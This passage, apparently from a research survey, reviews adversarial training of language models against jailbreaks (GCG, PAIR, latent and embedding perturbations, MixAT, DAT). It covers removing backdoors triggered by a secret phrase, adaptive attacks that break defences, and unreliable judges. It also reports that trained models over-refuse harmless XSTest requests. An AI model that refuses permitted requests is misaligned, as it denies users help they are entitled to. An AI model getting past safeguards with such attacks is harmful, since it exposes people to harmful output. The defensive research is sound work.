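The perturbations themselves caused the improvement. When the team trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Training with a one-step attack lowered it by 62.5 points, at least as much as training with a ten-step attack, but reduced general ability slightly more.

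They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace tests with text in general.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) split the model into f, which turns a prompt x into internal activations, and g, which turns those activations into an answer. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) a harmful answer, and the weight update then makes the safe answer more likely under that perturbation.

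Later layers represent more abstract properties of the text, so the team hoped that perturbing them would act more directly on the causes of harmful behaviour. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. They also penalised the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's on ordinary text. TRADES also uses KL divergence, but to compare one network's predictions with and without an attack.

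Training Llama3-8B with perturbations to both its embeddings and hidden layers lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training without perturbations lowered GCG's to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. With the perturbations, MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests.

The method also worked on backdoors triggered by a secret phrase that made the model answer harmfully. In one of five backdoored models, answers to prompts containing the phrase had an average safety score of −12.9. Ordinary safety training raised the score to −8.7, and adding hidden-layer perturbations raised it to 2.7, even though the phrase never appeared in the safety training. This is good evidence that hidden-layer perturbations can protect against some text not seen in that training.

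Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method is still in use. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) ran it for 500 steps with a 16-step PGD attack, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient version.

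### What takes the place of clean accuracy

For a language model, clean accuracy corresponds to at least general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. A model can keep its general ability and still refuse too many harmless requests, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as exaggerated refusal. XSTest measures this with 250 harmless requests that sound risky.

Over-refusal probably occurs because harmless words in the training requests become cues for refusal, an explanation that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports. Xhonneux's team had already noticed a case of this. Most of the harmful requests in their training data were phrased as commands, and the R2D2 model refused even a harmless request for a story when it was phrased as a command, but answered when it was worded differently.

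Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss the problem because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux's team added the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

*MixAT* reports these losses in more detail. Its method rewords a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version, so training covers both kinds of change. The table gives MMLU accuracy, an MT-Bench score out of 100 for the quality of open-ended answers, and the share of XSTest requests answered. The last column gives the share of 40 harmful behaviours for which at least one of several text attacks succeeded.

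| Model | Training | MMLU | Answer quality | XSTest | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 60.8% | 73.3 | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 58.0% | 65.7 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Latent | 58.3% | 67.3 | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Reworded text only | 60.2% | 58.6 | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 59.1% | 55.6 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 81.1% | 85.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
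| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 79.7% | 72.4 | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 80.7% | 70.3 | 47.2% | 7.5% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but MixAT made both models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the models would refuse less often in everyday use. The latent row shows the model that Sheshadri's team released, which answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests but almost all of the team's own harmless requests, so the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test.

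The quality of answers can fall even further. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, had another language model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. After CAT, the share of comparisons won fell from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B, from 86.0% to 45.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 91.1% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. GCG's success rate against Mistral also fell, from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's loss of answer quality is too large for most uses.

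Users may be able to adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. These methods often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. On Zephyr, scaling MixAT's adapter to between half and full strength kept good robustness with only small losses of usefulness. Scaling it above full strength made the model refuse much more often.

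### Whether internal robustness carries over to text

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason why it should. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its prompt. An attacker may change M of these examples by up to ρ each, while training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that the error under attack is at most

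(1 + Mρ²/N²)·Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with larger embedding perturbations lowers this limit on the error caused by changes to the input itself.

However, a lower limit may not mean a lower error. In their formula for the trained model, a very large ε also pushes every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays the same. Such a model would be hard to manipulate but useless. The theorem therefore makes carry-over plausible but does not show that a useful model can have it.

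Because of the bound, they added a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's share of comparisons won rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they had also cut the weight of the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain much of the change. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of comparisons won fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

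*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence from Fu and others that training on short adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt, also protects against much longer ones.

Training on embedding perturbations alone protects a model against only a narrow range of attacks. In the *MixAT* tests, Llama3-8B was trained with CAT, which uses such perturbations, and GCG then succeeded for 7.5% of behaviours and PAIR for 70%. When the model was trained on reworded text alone, GCG succeeded for 52.5%. Training on both worked much better than either alone, but only if the algorithm kept generating new attacks during training. When it generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of behaviours with at least one successful attack rose from 25% to 52.5%.

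Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to too little variety in the training requests. An embedding attack searches close to each training request, but people can ask for the same thing in ways that are far from all of them. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate many varied requests and then applies CAT to them. Generated images similarly improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

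They tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. One of their attacks used requests from a diffusion language model. The last column counts the behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | XSTest | GCG | Generated requests | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 44.4% | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 45.6% | 4% | 77% | 77% |
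| Generated requests, no perturbations | 53.6% | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The older methods had almost stopped GCG but remained vulnerable to a different kind of text. For the version of MixAT that also trains on GCG examples, at least one attack succeeded for 77% of behaviours, up from 15% in its original tests. The two studies used different behaviours and judges, but most of the increase came from the new attack, since no other attack succeeded for more than 4% of behaviours.

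DAT combines both kinds of protection, and its MMLU accuracy was almost the same as the original model's. Its lead is partly due to the choice of test, because its training requests came from the same method as the strongest attack. A new kind of attack could expose another gap. The XSTest scores are not comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the original model scored 98.0%, but the fall of about 20 points still shows substantial over-refusal.

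Varied requests did improve robustness. Raising the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%. More effective requests also helped. At equal levels of over-refusal, training on the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated requests stopped this attack for 78% of behaviours, while training on the 16 least effective stopped it for 39%.

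These experiments cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much adversarial training would change the robustness or usefulness of the largest current models.

### Adaptive attacks and unreliable judges

Defences that did well in early tests have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them, as happened with image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences of various kinds. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported success rates near zero. A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

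Scoring adds further uncertainty because researchers usually rely on another language model to judge whether a text is harmful, whereas an image's predicted label is easy to check. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successful had failed. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their judge had marked unsafe answers as safe.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out that judges often can't tell a usable harmful answer from a vague or nonsensical one. They train models to refuse and, if an attack succeeds, to prefer useless answers over usable ones. In most of their tests, this lowered both the attacks' success rate and the usefulness of the harmful answers that remained.
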